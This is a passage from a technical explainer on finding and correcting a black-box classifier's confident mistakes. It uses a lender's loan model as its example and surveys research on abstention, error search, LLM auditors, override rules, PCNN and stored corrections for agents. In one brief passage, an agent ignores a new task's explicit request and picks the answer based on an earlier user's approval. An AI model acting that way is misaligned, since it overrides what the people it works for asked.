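A vendor can also train its model to say "I don't know". In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model most for a right answer, less for declining and not at all for a wrong answer. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% of problems, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

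If the model originally attempted every problem, it got 20.9% right. The cautious version would then get 17.8% right and 8.9% wrong, and decline the other 73.3%. The share of its answers that are wrong would fall from 79.1% to a third.

In other experiments, the benefit of such training comes largely from better answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared abstention training with the simpler approach of leaving the model alone and withholding its least certain answers. They made both approaches answer the same share of questions, *c*, and split the error rate among those answers into three parts:

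error rate = *r*₀/*c* − *G*<sub>ans</sub> − *G*<sub>dis</sub> × (1 − *c*)/*c*.

Here *r*₀ is the original error rate when the model answers everything. *G*<sub>ans</sub> is the net number of answers that training corrects, divided by the number of questions answered. *G*<sub>dis</sub> is the share of the withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a filter withholds 30 answers, of which 25 are wrong. That leaves 15 mistakes among 70 answers, an error rate of 21.4%. Now suppose a trained model withholds just as many right and wrong answers as the filter did, but training has also corrected four of the 15 remaining mistakes. The error rate falls to 11 in 70, or 15.7%. This makes the trained model look much better at choosing when to decline, although its choice of what to withhold hasn't improved.

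Across three models and three sets of factual questions, Zhang and colleagues found that TruthRL, a leading method of abstention training, identified mistakes about as well as semantic entropy applied to the untrained model. Of the questions that TruthRL withheld, the original model got 84.29% wrong, compared with 84.64% for semantic entropy and 59.47% for a filter based on simple token probabilities. A comparison with only the weaker filter would have made the training look much better at picking out mistakes. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from its answers, with an average *G*<sub>ans</sub> of 5.07%.

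They then trained the models only to answer correctly and used a separate filter to withhold answers. With semantic entropy as the filter, the average error rate was practically the same as TruthRL's (0.17 percentage points lower), and with a probe it was about 1.5 points lower. The lender can also change how many questions the model answers by moving the filter's threshold, whereas the share TruthRL answered hardly changed even when Zhang and colleagues retrained it with different rewards for declining.

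## How are confident mistakes found when no signal is raised?

The classifier's refusals in the postcode with the closed factory pass most of the tests described so far because the score is high, the explanation is simple, and similar past borrowers defaulted. But neither the training data nor the past cases include new residents with secure jobs, so only new true outcomes can show that refusing them is a mistake.

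The lender could check confident predictions at random, but if 2% of them are wrong, it would need about 50 checks to find each mistake. Researchers have tried to find mistakes faster by directing the checks towards suspicious groups, learning rules from a record of errors, collecting reports from users and, most recently, having a language model probe the black box. All four methods find real faults, but they also produce convincing patterns that are false or trivial, so someone still has to confirm each pattern.

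### Searching where mistakes cluster

Lakkaraju and colleagues designed a search for unknown unknowns that works with a limited budget of checks. It requires an oracle, meaning a source of true labels, such as a person who examines each case. The search goes like this:

1. Choose the label for which mistakes matter most, and collect the cases that the model gave this label with a confidence above some threshold.
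2. Sort these cases into groups that share a short description, such as "this postcode, and debts below 10,000". A program picks the descriptions one at a time, favouring those that cover many cases with similar features and similar scores.
3. Ask the oracle about one random case from each group.
4. For each group, add the average payoff so far to a bonus for uncertainty, and check another case from the group with the highest total. A check pays 1 if it finds a mistake and 0 if it doesn't, minus a charge for its cost.
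5. Repeat step 4 until the budget runs out.

The groups matter because a model probably handles similar cases with similar scores in the same way, so if it gets one wrong, it may get the others wrong too. The bonus keeps the search from settling too early on the first group where it finds mistakes. The standard bonus is √(2 ln *N* / *n*), where *N* is the total number of checks and *n* is the number in that group.

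Suppose the lender has found four mistakes in ten checks of group A and none in two checks of group B. Ignoring costs, A's total is 0.40 + 0.70 = 1.10 and B's is 0 + 1.58 = 1.58, so the next check goes to B. After three more checks of B without a mistake, B's total falls to 1.04 and A's rises to 1.14, so the search returns to A. Lakkaraju and colleagues also give older results less weight, because each check removes a case from its group and changes the share of mistakes among the rest.

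They tested the search on three sets of texts and one set of cat and dog photographs. They created blind spots deliberately, for example by training on electronics reviews and testing on book reviews, or by leaving every dog that wasn't black out of the training photographs. The confidence threshold was 0.65, and the search could check 20% of the confident cases. On the photographs, the search scored higher than checking at random, checking the least confident cases first, or checking the photographs least like the training data. It checked many of the brown dogs and white chihuahuas missing from the training data, but few of the white cats the model had trained on.

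A threshold of 0.65 is low, however. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, point out that 35% of a well-calibrated model's predictions at that score should be wrong, so finding those mistakes reveals nothing new about the model. They propose dividing the number of mistakes found by the number the scores imply. If the lender checks 100 refusals with a score of 0.95 and finds 15 mistakes, the ratio is 15/5 = 3, which indicates overconfidence.

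By this measure, the search by Lakkaraju and colleagues looks less impressive. It was about as efficient as checking the least confident cases first on two of the text datasets, and it did no better than that on cat and dog photographs. On the photographs, Maurer and Bennette's own search had a typical ratio 1.6 times as high. It gives larger rewards for finding mistakes made with higher confidence, encourages checks in different regions, and re-estimates each case's chance of being wrong after every check.

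A search for a language model's mistakes can generate new questions instead of choosing from a fixed set. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule to divide the effort between new topics and variations on questions the model got wrong. A second language model writes the questions and uses web searches and code to establish the right answers. On questions based on a standard exam, a small Llama model got 86% of ProbeLLM's questions wrong, compared with 67% and 46% of those from two earlier search methods. These figures measure how well each method finds failures, not how often the model fails in ordinary use.

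Huang and colleagues then group the failures and have a language model describe what each group has in common. They pair failures at the edge of the group with the most similar questions that the model answered correctly, which keeps the description from becoming too broad. A lender could do the same by comparing residents of the postcode whom the classifier wrongly refused with those it correctly refused. If the first group mostly had secure jobs and the second didn't, the lender would know to limit the description to residents with secure jobs.

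### Learning rules from a record of mistakes

If the lender already has a record of right and wrong predictions, a program can search it for conditions in which the model tends to fail. *Towards Automated Error Analysis* (Gao, Singh and Mooney, 2022) did this for two question-answering models, one of which answered questions about images. The researchers described each question by its words, broader categories for those words and the objects in any accompanying image. A program then looked for combinations of these features that predicted a wrong answer at least 60% of the time. It set aside the mistakes its rules already covered and searched the rest, for up to 50 rounds. The researchers tested the rules on a tenth of the data that they had held back, and dropped any rule whose predictions of a wrong answer were right less than 60% of the time.

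For the image model, this left 404 rules that covered 14.1% of its mistakes. For the other model, which answered common-sense questions, 81 rules covered 60.8%. One rule was that the image model's answer is probably wrong if the question begins with "what" and mentions a letter. The model got 82.7% of such questions wrong because it couldn't read text in images.

Other rules exposed the same kind of marking error that Terven and colleagues found. In one case, the image model answered that boys in soccer uniforms were on a "field", and this was marked wrong because the expected answer was "soccer field". A lender could make a similar error if it recorded a late payment as a default and then learned a rule about applicants whose banks are slow to transfer money.

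Some rules may also be flukes. Several of Gao and colleagues' examples cover only a few hundredths of a percent of the questions. Suppose a model gets 30% of all questions wrong, and a rule passes if the model gets at least 60% of the test questions it covers wrong. A meaningless rule that covers three test questions still has about a 22% chance of passing.

In related work, people suggest the conditions. In *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (2025), the conditions can concern the model, a sensor or the surroundings, and a program learns which of them signal a mistake for each predicted label. *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification* (2023) reports that such rules found errors in classifying movements with an F1 score of up to 0.984 out of 1. The F1 score combines precision with the share of mistakes caught.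 The program can't use conditions that nobody suggested or learn from mistakes that nobody recorded.

### Reports from users

Users may notice failures that the lender never thought to look for. For *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) collected 163 short descriptions of why a model had failed to tell whether a person was wearing glasses. They gave ten machine-learning practitioners these reports and a tool for exploring them. Seven suspected that the model had trouble with thin, clear or missing rims, and five suspected trouble with dark or tinted lenses.

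Reports alone can't confirm such a suspicion, because they describe only failures. Suppose 40 reports mention clear frames. If 50 people with clear frames used the system, it failed for 80% of them, but if 4,000 did, it failed for only 1%. The reported cause may also be wrong. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the people reported as wearing clear frames might all have worn them low on the nose, and that the low position might have confused the model.

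Their tool offers a check for each problem. The practitioner can find out how often the model fails by collecting new photographs of people with clear frames and running the model on them, and can test the cause by darkening the frames in a photograph to see whether the prediction changes. Cabrera and colleagues also retrained the model with 673 extra photographs, many of them showing the suspected weak spots. At almost every size of training set, these improved the model more than 644 ordinary photographs did, so at least some of the suspicions were probably right.

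Paid workers wrote these reports, and they saw only photographs that the model had already got wrong, so the study doesn't show how many failures ordinary users would notice. Cabrera and colleagues expect the method to work poorly for financial data, where people can't easily see that an output is wrong. The lender would also hear only from applicants the classifier wrongly refused, because those it wrongly accepted would have no reason to complain.

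### A language model as auditor

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested whether a language model could find faults in a black box by querying it. They trained eight models on records of stroke patients to predict either death or a combined outcome of death or dependency within six months. They then made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in each copy: predictions that were too low for a group of patients, a risk factor that worked in the wrong direction, or a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary cut-off, such as a certain age.

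GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, audited each of the 32 models three times. It could write code to query each model but had no access to the model's inner workings or to patient outcomes. It was told about the three kinds of problem, but not that some models contained planted flaws.

The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest reversed risk factor. Liu and Yang's purpose-built script found all 24 flaws, but they knew what kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors.

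Precision was much worse. The auditor reported 1,132 problems, of which a program could check 1,089 by querying the models. Of these, 655, or 60%, failed the check. Most reports described a jump in risk, and to pass, the jump had to change the average patient's odds by about 28% or more. Liu and Yang later looked at what the failed reports described:

| Result | Reports | Share of checkable reports |
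| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed the check | 434 | 40% |
| Failed, but the effect was real on average and too small to pass | 412 | 38% |
| Failed, but the effect was real for at least 5% of patients | 79 | 7% |
| Failed, and not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Three-quarters of the failed reports therefore described something the model really did, though the effect was small or limited to some patients. Liu and Yang chose these categories after seeing the results, so the exact split is less reliable than the 60%.

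A user couldn't tell from the number of reported problems whether a model had a serious one. The auditor listed an average of 17.3 problems per run on clean models and 10.0 on flawed ones. It listed the most for types of model whose predictions naturally move in small steps. The order of the list was more useful, since the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 runs that found it. But the auditor also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, and in 11 of those runs the first problem wasn't in the model. A user would have to check the top item before acting on it.

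Even a report that passes the check shows only how the model behaves, not whether that behaviour is a mistake. An auditor might well notice that the lender's classifier refuses nearly everyone from one postcode, but it would need repayment data to tell whether that is wrong. Liu and Yang also asked for relationships in the clean models that medical knowledge wouldn't predict. Only 11% of these held in later patients, compared with 6% of random pairs of factors.

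### Adding confirmed mistakes to the case base

After the lender confirms a mistake, it can store the application with the classifier's prediction and the true outcome. The next new resident with a secure job will then have a similar past case that ended in repayment. One such case may not be enough, because the trust score's filter could discard it as unusual and ICM would weigh it against several defaulters. Checking more applications from the same group therefore helps.

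The lender should also store the predictions that turn out to be right. Suppose it checks 200 refusals in a group, finds that ten were wrong, and stores only those ten. The stored cases most similar to the next applicant may then all be mistakes, although the classifier was correct in 95% of the refusals the lender checked.

Checking only flagged predictions creates another bias. In the earlier example, the flag missed 120 of the classifier's 400 mistakes. If the lender never checks the 8,760 unflagged predictions, it won't learn about those 120, and the flag will appear in its records to catch every mistake. Any rule or score built from those records will miss the same kinds of mistakes.

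In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) check every low-confidence prediction and a random sample of the rest. They weight each mistake they find by 1 divided by its chance of being checked. If the lender spot-checks 5% of the unflagged predictions, it makes 438 extra checks and finds about six mistakes. Each counts as 20, which gives the correct estimate of 120. The estimate is rough, because the lender could easily find four or eight mistakes instead, which would give 80 or 160.

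Their method also uses the mistakes it finds to adjust the confidence threshold below which it checks everything. Let α be the share of mistakes that the lender is willing to leave unchecked, γ the spot-check rate and η a step size. A mistake found by a spot check raises the threshold by η(1 − γ − α)/γ, and a mistake found below the threshold lowers it by ηα. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and η = 0.01, the threshold rises by 0.17 in the first case and falls by 0.001 in the second. The rise is so large because spot checks find only about one in 20 confident mistakes, so each one found represents about 20.

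Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of mistakes left unchecked differs from α by at most (1/η + 1/γ) divided by the expected number of mistakes. This holds for any data and any confidence score, even a bad one. But with these settings and 400 expected mistakes, the limit is 120/400 = 0.3, so the share could be as high as 40% when the target is 10%. The guarantee becomes useful only after thousands of mistakes, which a good classifier takes a long time to make. The share was usually close to the target in their tests, which covered labelling texts and images and judging whether chatbot answers were safe.

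The proof assumes that a check always reveals the truth. But a loan officer who reviews a refusal can't see whether the applicant would have repaid, so the only real spot check is to grant the loan. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) studied small loans in Spain from the lender Monedo, which had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of those it had approved in the usual way, so a model tested only on the usual loans would look better than it is.

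The random sample was expensive because it included about 1,300 bad loans. As a cheaper alternative, Kozodoi and colleagues fill in the missing outcomes of refused applicants at random, using probabilities from an earlier scoring model. This estimated a new model's overall performance better than ignoring refused applicants did. However, it can't reveal the earlier model's confident mistakes, because if that model wrongly gave an applicant a very high probability of default, the filled-in outcome will nearly always be "default".

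## How can past cases change the prediction itself?

A lender that has stored confirmed mistakes can both flag the next similar application and correct the classifier's decision on it. For example, if the classifier refuses a new resident with a secure job, but nearly all similar past applicants repaid, the lender could override the refusal and grant the loan.

Overriding a prediction can fix a mistake or replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Comparing photographs with past cases has raised the accuracy of image classifiers by between half a percentage point and about 12 points. Stored corrections have helped language models a great deal on some tasks and not at all on others. The benefit depends largely on whether the system can find a good replacement, which is often harder than noticing that the original prediction is doubtful.

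### When an override is worth the risk

Suppose a bad loan costs the lender 5 and refusing a good applicant costs 1 in lost profit. The classifier refuses an applicant, but past cases suggest a 70% chance of repayment. Keeping the refusal has an expected cost of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, and granting the loan has an expected cost of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. The lender should keep the refusal, even though it is probably wrong, and override it only if the chance of repayment is above 5/6, or about 83%.

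Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates*, give a general form of this rule. Let *B* be the cost of breaking a right prediction and *R* the benefit of repairing a wrong one. The system should override only if

probability that the new label is right / probability that the old label is right > *B*/*R*.

For the lender, *B*/*R* is 5, which gives the same 83%. Träuble and colleagues considered a different use, in which a company stores predictions such as photo tags and must decide which ones to change when a better model comes out. Even if the new tags are better on average, they may break a search that used to work for one user. *B* can therefore be larger than *R* even when the two labels are equally important.

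The probabilities can come from combining several models. Träuble and colleagues start with equal belief in every label, then multiply by how often each model gives its answer when that label is the true one. In the earlier example, the black box is right 96% of the time and the case-based system 90% of the time. Suppose these rates are the same for both outcomes. When the two systems disagree, the case-based answer is (0.90/0.10) × (0.04/0.96) = 0.375 times as likely to be right as the black box's, so the lender should keep the black box's prediction even if repairs and breakages matter equally. This calculation assumes that the two systems make mistakes independently. If they share training data, the ratio is likely to be even lower.

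A group of past cases that closely match the new one gives better probabilities, but small groups are unreliable. Suppose nine of the ten most similar applicants repaid. That rate is above the 83% threshold, but the true rate for such people could still be below it. If the true rate were only 75%, granting the loan would lose money, yet nine or more out of ten would still repay about 24% of the time. At the same true rate, 90 or more repayments out of 100 would be very unlikely.

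### Why finding a mistake is easier than fixing it

With only two possible outcomes, knowing that a prediction is wrong is enough to know the right answer. With more outcomes, a system can be good at detecting mistakes and still make the predictions worse by trying to correct them.

Suppose the lender uses another classifier to send customers' letters to one of five departments. A detector flags 100 letters that the classifier has sent to "complaints". Only 40 of them belong there. Of the rest, 30 belong in "repayments" and 10 in each of the other three departments. The detector is doing well, because 60% of its flags mark real mistakes. But if the lender moves all 100 letters to "repayments", the next most likely department, the results are:

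| Effect of the override | Letters |
| --- | --- |
| Repaired (wrong before, right now) | 30 |
| Broken (right before, wrong now) | 40 |
| Moved from one wrong department to another | 30 |

The number of correctly sorted letters falls from 40 to 30. In general, if a share *d* of the flags mark real mistakes and the replacement is correct for a share *r* of those mistakes, overriding raises accuracy only when *d* × *r* is greater than 1 − *d*. With *d* at 60%, the replacement would have to be correct for more than two-thirds of the mistakes, but here it is correct for only half. If *d* were 80%, it would have to be correct for more than a quarter.

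*Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* describes this situation as a limit on correction rules. When a well-trained model can't tell a group of cases apart, it gives them all the most likely label. A detector can learn that this label is unusually unreliable for the group, but every other label is even less likely to be right. Only new information that separates the cases will help, such as a word that appears in repayment letters but not in complaints. The paper suggests this is why correction rules helped less in *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification*, where the model chose among five kinds of movement.

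*Probabilistic Foundations* also proves that moving cases to a new label lowers that label's precision if the label is correct less often for the moved cases than for those already there. If 90% of the letters in "repayments" belong there, adding a group in which only 30% do will lower that percentage. However, overall accuracy can still rise. If 45 of the 100 letters belonged in "repayments" and 35 in "complaints", moving them all from "complaints" to "repayments" would correct 45 letters and misroute 35, even though precision for "repayments" would fall.

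A lender testing an override on its records should therefore count repairs and breakages separately. The change in accuracy shows only the difference between them, so a gain of ten correct predictions could come from 10 repairs and no breakages or from 210 repairs and 200 breakages. The second system changes 410 predictions for the same gain, which is worse if breakages annoy customers or cost more than repairs save.

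The lender can also use the two counts to check whether a gain could be luck. If an override had no real effect, repairs and breakages would be equally likely, and the typical difference between them would be about the square root of their sum. With 30 repairs and 20 breakages, the difference is 10 and the typical chance difference is about 7, so the lender would need more data.

### Re-ranking a classifier's top answers

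PCNN, short for "probable-class nearest neighbors", uses past cases to choose among a classifier's leading answers. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, tested it on photographs of birds, cars and dogs, where the classifier has to tell apart as many as 200 similar kinds. The classifier stays frozen, meaning that nobody retrains it. For a new photograph of a bird, the method works like this:

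1. Take the ten species to which the classifier gives the highest scores.
2. For each of the ten, find the training image of that species that is most similar to the new photograph.
3. Give the new photograph and each retrieved image to a comparator, a second network that returns a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the two are to show the same species.
4. Multiply the comparator's number by the classifier's score for that species.
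5. Rank the ten species again by these products and predict the one at the top.

Suppose the classifier gives 0.55 to one species and 0.40 to another. The comparator gives 0.3 to the retrieved image of the first species and 0.9 to the retrieved image of the second. Multiplying the scores gives 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.165 for the first species and 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.36 for the second, so the prediction changes to the second species.

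In one of Nguyen and colleagues' real examples, the photograph showed a lazuli bunting, a songbird. The classifier gave 57% to the indigo bunting, 24% to the blue grosbeak and 16% to the lazuli bunting. The comparator gave the indigo bunting 0.00, the grosbeak 0.36 and the lazuli bunting 0.98. Multiplying the two numbers for each species moved the lazuli bunting from third place to first, with about 0.16 against about 0.09 for the grosbeak and zero for the indigo bunting.

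To train the comparator, Nguyen and colleagues paired each training photograph with up to ten of the most similar images of the same species. For the "different" pairs, they used the closest image from each wrong species among the classifier's top ten, which gave nine or ten pairs per photograph. These wrong species look much like the right one, so the comparator must learn the fine details that distinguish them. When the researchers drew the "different" pairs from random species instead, the final accuracy on birds was 86.55%, about two points lower.

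The similarity measure has to be trained. Re-ranking the ten species using only an ordinary measure of similarity between the classifier's internal features got 60.20% of the birds right, compared with 85.83% for the classifier alone.

The table gives the share of test photographs that each method labelled correctly. "Comparator alone" ranks the ten candidates by the comparator's number, without using the classifier's score.

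| Photographs | Classifier | Comparator alone | Product of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds, strong classifier | 85.83% | 87.72% | 88.59% |
| Birds, weaker classifier | 62.81% | 71.92% | 74.59% |
| Cars | 89.73% | 89.90% | 91.06% |
| Dogs | 85.82% | 83.39% | 86.31% |

The weaker bird classifier gained the most, 11.78 points, because it had the most mistakes to correct. On dogs, the gain of 0.49 points means about 42 more photographs classified correctly out of 8,580. Letting the comparator decide alone would have lost about 208. The classifier's score contains evidence that the comparator lacks, so ignoring it can cause more mistakes than the comparator corrects.

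The original prediction deserves more weight when the classifier is better. Nguyen and colleagues took the comparator they had trained with the strong bird classifier and paired it with five classifiers that had not been used in its training. For four of the five, the comparator alone did better than the product. One weak classifier's accuracy rose from 60.22% to 83.60% with the product and to 84.38% with the comparator alone. The strong classifier used to train the comparator gets 85.83% by itself, so anyone who has it would do better to use it directly than to correct a weak classifier with the comparator.

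The method also can't choose a label that isn't among its candidates. For the strong bird classifier, the right species was among the top ten for 98.64% of photographs, which is the highest accuracy the method could reach. PCNN reached 88.59%, so most of its mistakes happened even though the right species was among the candidates.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the past cases. When the researchers randomly discarded two-thirds of the stored images, accuracy fell only from 88.43% to 88.19% on birds and rose slightly on dogs. The comparator had already learned from all the images, and that learning seems to matter more than showing it the closest possible past case.

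With ten candidates, the comparisons made PCNN about 7.3 times slower than the classifier alone. Skipping every species to which the classifier gave a probability below 1% cut the number of comparisons to about a quarter and lowered accuracy by only 0.08 points.

Our lender's loan classifier has two labels, so both are always candidates. Suppose it gives the victim of identity theft 0.90 for "will default" and 0.10 for "will repay", which leads to a refusal. A trained comparator gives 0.05 to the nearest defaulter and 0.80 to the nearest borrower who repaid, an earlier victim. Multiplying the two scores for each label gives 0.045 for "will default" and 0.08 for "will repay", so PCNN would grant the loan. If the classifier had given 0.99 to "will default", as it did for the postcode with the closed factory, the same comparator scores would give about 0.05 and 0.008, and the refusal would stand.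 Multiplying the scores therefore makes confident predictions harder to overturn, even when they are wrong.

PCNN also changes the label whenever another product is higher, which gives a breakage the same weight as a repair. A lender with a cost ratio of 5 would want a wider margin than 0.08 to 0.045 before changing a label. The products aren't probabilities, so the lender would first have to calibrate them on past loans. Nguyen and colleagues tested PCNN only on photographs, and a comparator for loan applications would have to be trained on many borrowers with known outcomes.

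### Giving a language model its past corrections

Past corrections can change a language model's answer, even though the model has no fixed list of labels to re-rank, because the answer depends on the text in the prompt. A system can store corrections, retrieve the ones that seem relevant to a new question and add them to the prompt. This requires no access to the model's inner workings.

In *Learning to Repair*, Tandon, Madaan and colleagues (2021) tried an early version with a model that writes the steps for everyday tasks such as baking a cake. They stored users' general comments on its mistakes and trained a separate corrector to turn a comment into a specific edit. Repair improved by up to 30 points on mistakes that users had commented on, but by at most 7 points on new tasks, where the system had to rely on comments about similar past tasks.

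Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2022), in *MemPrompt*, dropped the trained corrector and added the comments directly to the question. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, might answer "What word is similar to *good*?" with "wood". With each answer, it also generated an interpretation of the question, in this case that the user wanted a word that sounds similar. The user could then reply that "similar to" refers to meaning. The system stored the question and the reply, and attached the reply to any later question that was similar enough to the stored one.

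The user doesn't need to know the right answer, only what the question meant. Simulated users supplied the replies in the experiments, which gave these results:

| Task | Without stored replies | With stored replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding questions about words | 37% | 98% |
| Moral judgements, with replies from a fixed list | 48.3% | 60.0% |
| Moral judgements, with replies in free text | 34.4% | 45.2% |

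The word questions suit the method unusually well because one reply about the meaning of "similar to" settles every later question with that phrase. The moral judgements vary more, and two situations can involve the same principle without sharing any words. Madaan and colleagues had to train a special retrieval method for the free-text version, because a standard one reached only 38.5%. They also sampled cases in which GPT-3 still misunderstood the situation and found that the system had retrieved an irrelevant reply in 18% of them.

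Similarly, an employee at the lender might correct the model's outdated answer about early repayment by noting that personal loans now require fourteen days' notice. This correction will help the next employee who asks about personal loans, but if the system also retrieves it for a question about business loans, it may turn a right answer into a wrong one.

### Testing corrections before reusing them

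Recent work applies the same idea to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools. *COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) checks each correction before storing it. When an agent's action fails, the system tries up to four small changes from the same starting point and keeps a change only if a program confirms that it works better. Suppose someone asks a database for people aged at least 18 and the agent writes "age > 18", which leaves out the 18-year-olds. The system tests "age >= 18" and, if the result improves, stores the correction with the condition that the request must include the boundary value.

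With an open OpenAI model, this memory improved results on all 12 sets of tasks, by an average of 12.6 points over two agent designs. In one design, storing untested suggestions raised scores by 5.2 points across four kinds of task, while the full method raised them by 18.5. When the researchers shuffled the tested corrections so that the agent received ones meant for other situations, its score fell 1.1 points below its score with no corrections.

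The stored condition matters most when a new request looks like an old one but needs a different answer, such as a request for people strictly above 18. On such requests, removing the conditions raised the share of the agent's used corrections that did harm from 11.8% to 34.2%. On ordinary requests, the share rose only from 4.2% to 6.1%, so a lender that tested its memory only on ordinary requests would hardly notice that the conditions were missing.

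Pu and colleagues also counted repairs and breakages, by running 120 tasks in each of five areas with and without the memory. Over all 600 tasks, the memory repaired 94 more than it broke. The margin was much narrower in formal verification, where the agent has to write programs that a computer can prove correct. There the memory repaired 17 tasks and broke 11, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time.

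A second set of experiments from September 2026 had mixed results. Zhang and Lin (2026), in *After the Fix*, had agents fail at a task and then repair it with the help of feedback from a simulated user. They gave the record of that task to an agent working on a different but related one. In one condition the record stopped at the failure, and in another it continued to the accepted repair. They used ThinkingBox, a set of insurance and consulting procedures, and APEX, a set of banking, law and consulting tasks. In one version of APEX, the agent also inherited the files from the earlier task. The table shows how many of 100 new tasks succeeded:

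| Record given to the agent | ThinkingBox | APEX, with files | APEX, text only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42 | 44 | 47 |
| Failed attempt | 23 | 42 | 45 |
| Failed attempt and repair | 67 | 41 | 45 |

On ThinkingBox, adding the repair to the record of a failed attempt turned 46 failures into successes and two successes into failures. But on 22 of those 46 tasks, the agent had also succeeded without any record, so the repair only offset the harm done by the failed attempt. Comparing corrected memory with uncorrected memory therefore overstates the memory's value. The fair comparison is with an agent that has no record, and the gain over that agent was 25 points.

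On APEX, the text-only version's result stayed at 45 because it fixed ten tasks and broke ten others. Zhang and Lin traced some of the difference between ThinkingBox and APEX to what the agents carried over from past cases. A ThinkingBox agent often had to open a ticket before acting and close it afterwards, and that procedure was still right for the next customer. In one APEX task, the record listed a method of valuing a company as approved by the user, but the new task explicitly asked for a different method. The agent calculated both answers and chose the one based on the old approval.

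Other studies report similar failures. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) examined programming tasks that an agent solved without memories but failed with them. Some memories looked relevant but led to wrong assumptions, some led the agent to rely on superficial checks, and some offered good habits that didn't fit the task. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents didn't consistently learn from their own failed attempts, and that poorly matched experience could make them perform worse. A lender should therefore store the reason for each correction and the kind of loan it covers, and let the model answer without a correction when none clearly fits.

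### Retraining the model or asking a person

A retrained model can learn from all the corrections at once and needs no search through past cases, so retraining seems more thorough. *Fast Construction of Correcting Ensembles for Legacy Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2018) notes that training can also introduce new errors while it removes old ones. When the vendor releases a new version, the lender should run both versions on past loans and count how many errors the new one fixes and how many it introduces.

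One alternative is to leave the model unchanged and attach a small corrector to it. According to *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018), a corrector should be simple and quick to train, preserve the model's existing skills, and accept new corrections without undoing earlier ones. The paper describes a pedestrian-detection network that sometimes falsely detected pedestrians in images. A single weighted sum of signals was enough to remove several of these false detections without harming the rest, but performance began to decline as the number of errors to remove grew.

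*High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* (2021) divides such a corrector into a part that detects risky situations and a part that changes the decision. The first part uses the model's internal signals as well as its inputs and outputs, so the lender, who cannot see those signals, cannot use this version.

*Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* (2024) bounds the probability that a corrector accepts a right decision and the probability that it rejects a wrong one. The first is especially important for a good classifier. The flag in the first section marked 10% of the right predictions, so reversing every prediction it marked would more than double the number of mistakes. If it marked only 1% of them, reversal would repair 280 predictions and break 96, cutting the number of mistakes from 400 to 216.

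Stored corrections can also be combined with retraining. Madaan and colleagues suggest using them to prevent repeated mistakes until the next retraining, then training the model on them. Before retraining, the lender can delete a bad correction in seconds, but removing its effect from a trained model is much harder.

The lender can also hand the case to a person. *DECIDER* (Subramanyam, Thopalli and colleagues, 2024) gives two responses to a probable failure, correcting the prediction and deferring to an expert. The rule about expected costs covers both. Suppose each wrongly sorted letter among the 100 flagged costs 1. Keeping the classifier's choice costs 0.60 per letter, and moving them all to "repayments" costs 0.70. Having a clerk read each letter costs 0.10, plus 0.05 because the clerk makes a mistake 5% of the time, for a total of 0.15. Deferral is clearly best, because the clerk can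 see the answer by reading the letter.

Nobody can tell from a loan application whether the applicant will repay, so past cases may be better evidence than a loan officer's own forecast. The officer may be more useful for checking whether those cases apply.

When the lender turns refusals into loans, it eventually sees which are repaid, so it can count how many of these changes corrected a mistake and how many introduced one. It can't do this for approvals it turns into refusals unless it grants a random few of those loans anyway.

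## When does an earlier case with a different outcome count against a prediction?

Suppose the lender's classifier predicts that an applicant will repay, but a search of past cases finds a similar borrower who defaulted. That default may not count against the prediction, because some difference between the two people may explain the different outcomes. Lawyers face the same problem when they ask whether an earlier court decision applies to a new case. Researchers in AI and law have turned the lawyers' answer into rules that a program can apply.

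Under the main rule, a contrary past case counts against a prediction if, on every relevant feature, the new case is at least as strong for the contrary outcome as the past case was. This works well when the past cases are decisions people made on consistent grounds, but much less well for outcomes that depend partly on luck, such as whether a borrower repays, because one contrary case then proves little. Language models tend to follow past decisions they see in their prompts, even wrongly recorded ones.

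### Reasoning from a stronger case

Suppose a past borrower who earned 30,000 a year and had debts of 10,000 defaulted. A new applicant earns 25,000, has debts of 12,000 and is otherwise the same, but the classifier predicts repayment. The past case counts against this prediction because the new applicant has less income and more debt, which gives even more reason to expect a default. Lawyers call this reasoning a fortiori, "with even stronger reason".

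If the new applicant earns 45,000 instead, they still have more debt than the past borrower, but they also have a higher income, and the extra income may be enough to repay the loan. The lender can therefore distinguish the past case, which means pointing to a relevant difference that stops it from applying. This removes one objection to the prediction but doesn't show that the applicant will repay.

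*A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) sets out a formal version of the rule that John Horty developed. Each feature needs a direction. For example, lower income and higher debts both favour default. A past case *G* with outcome *s* forces the same outcome for a new case *F* if *F* favours *s* at least as much as *G* does on every feature.

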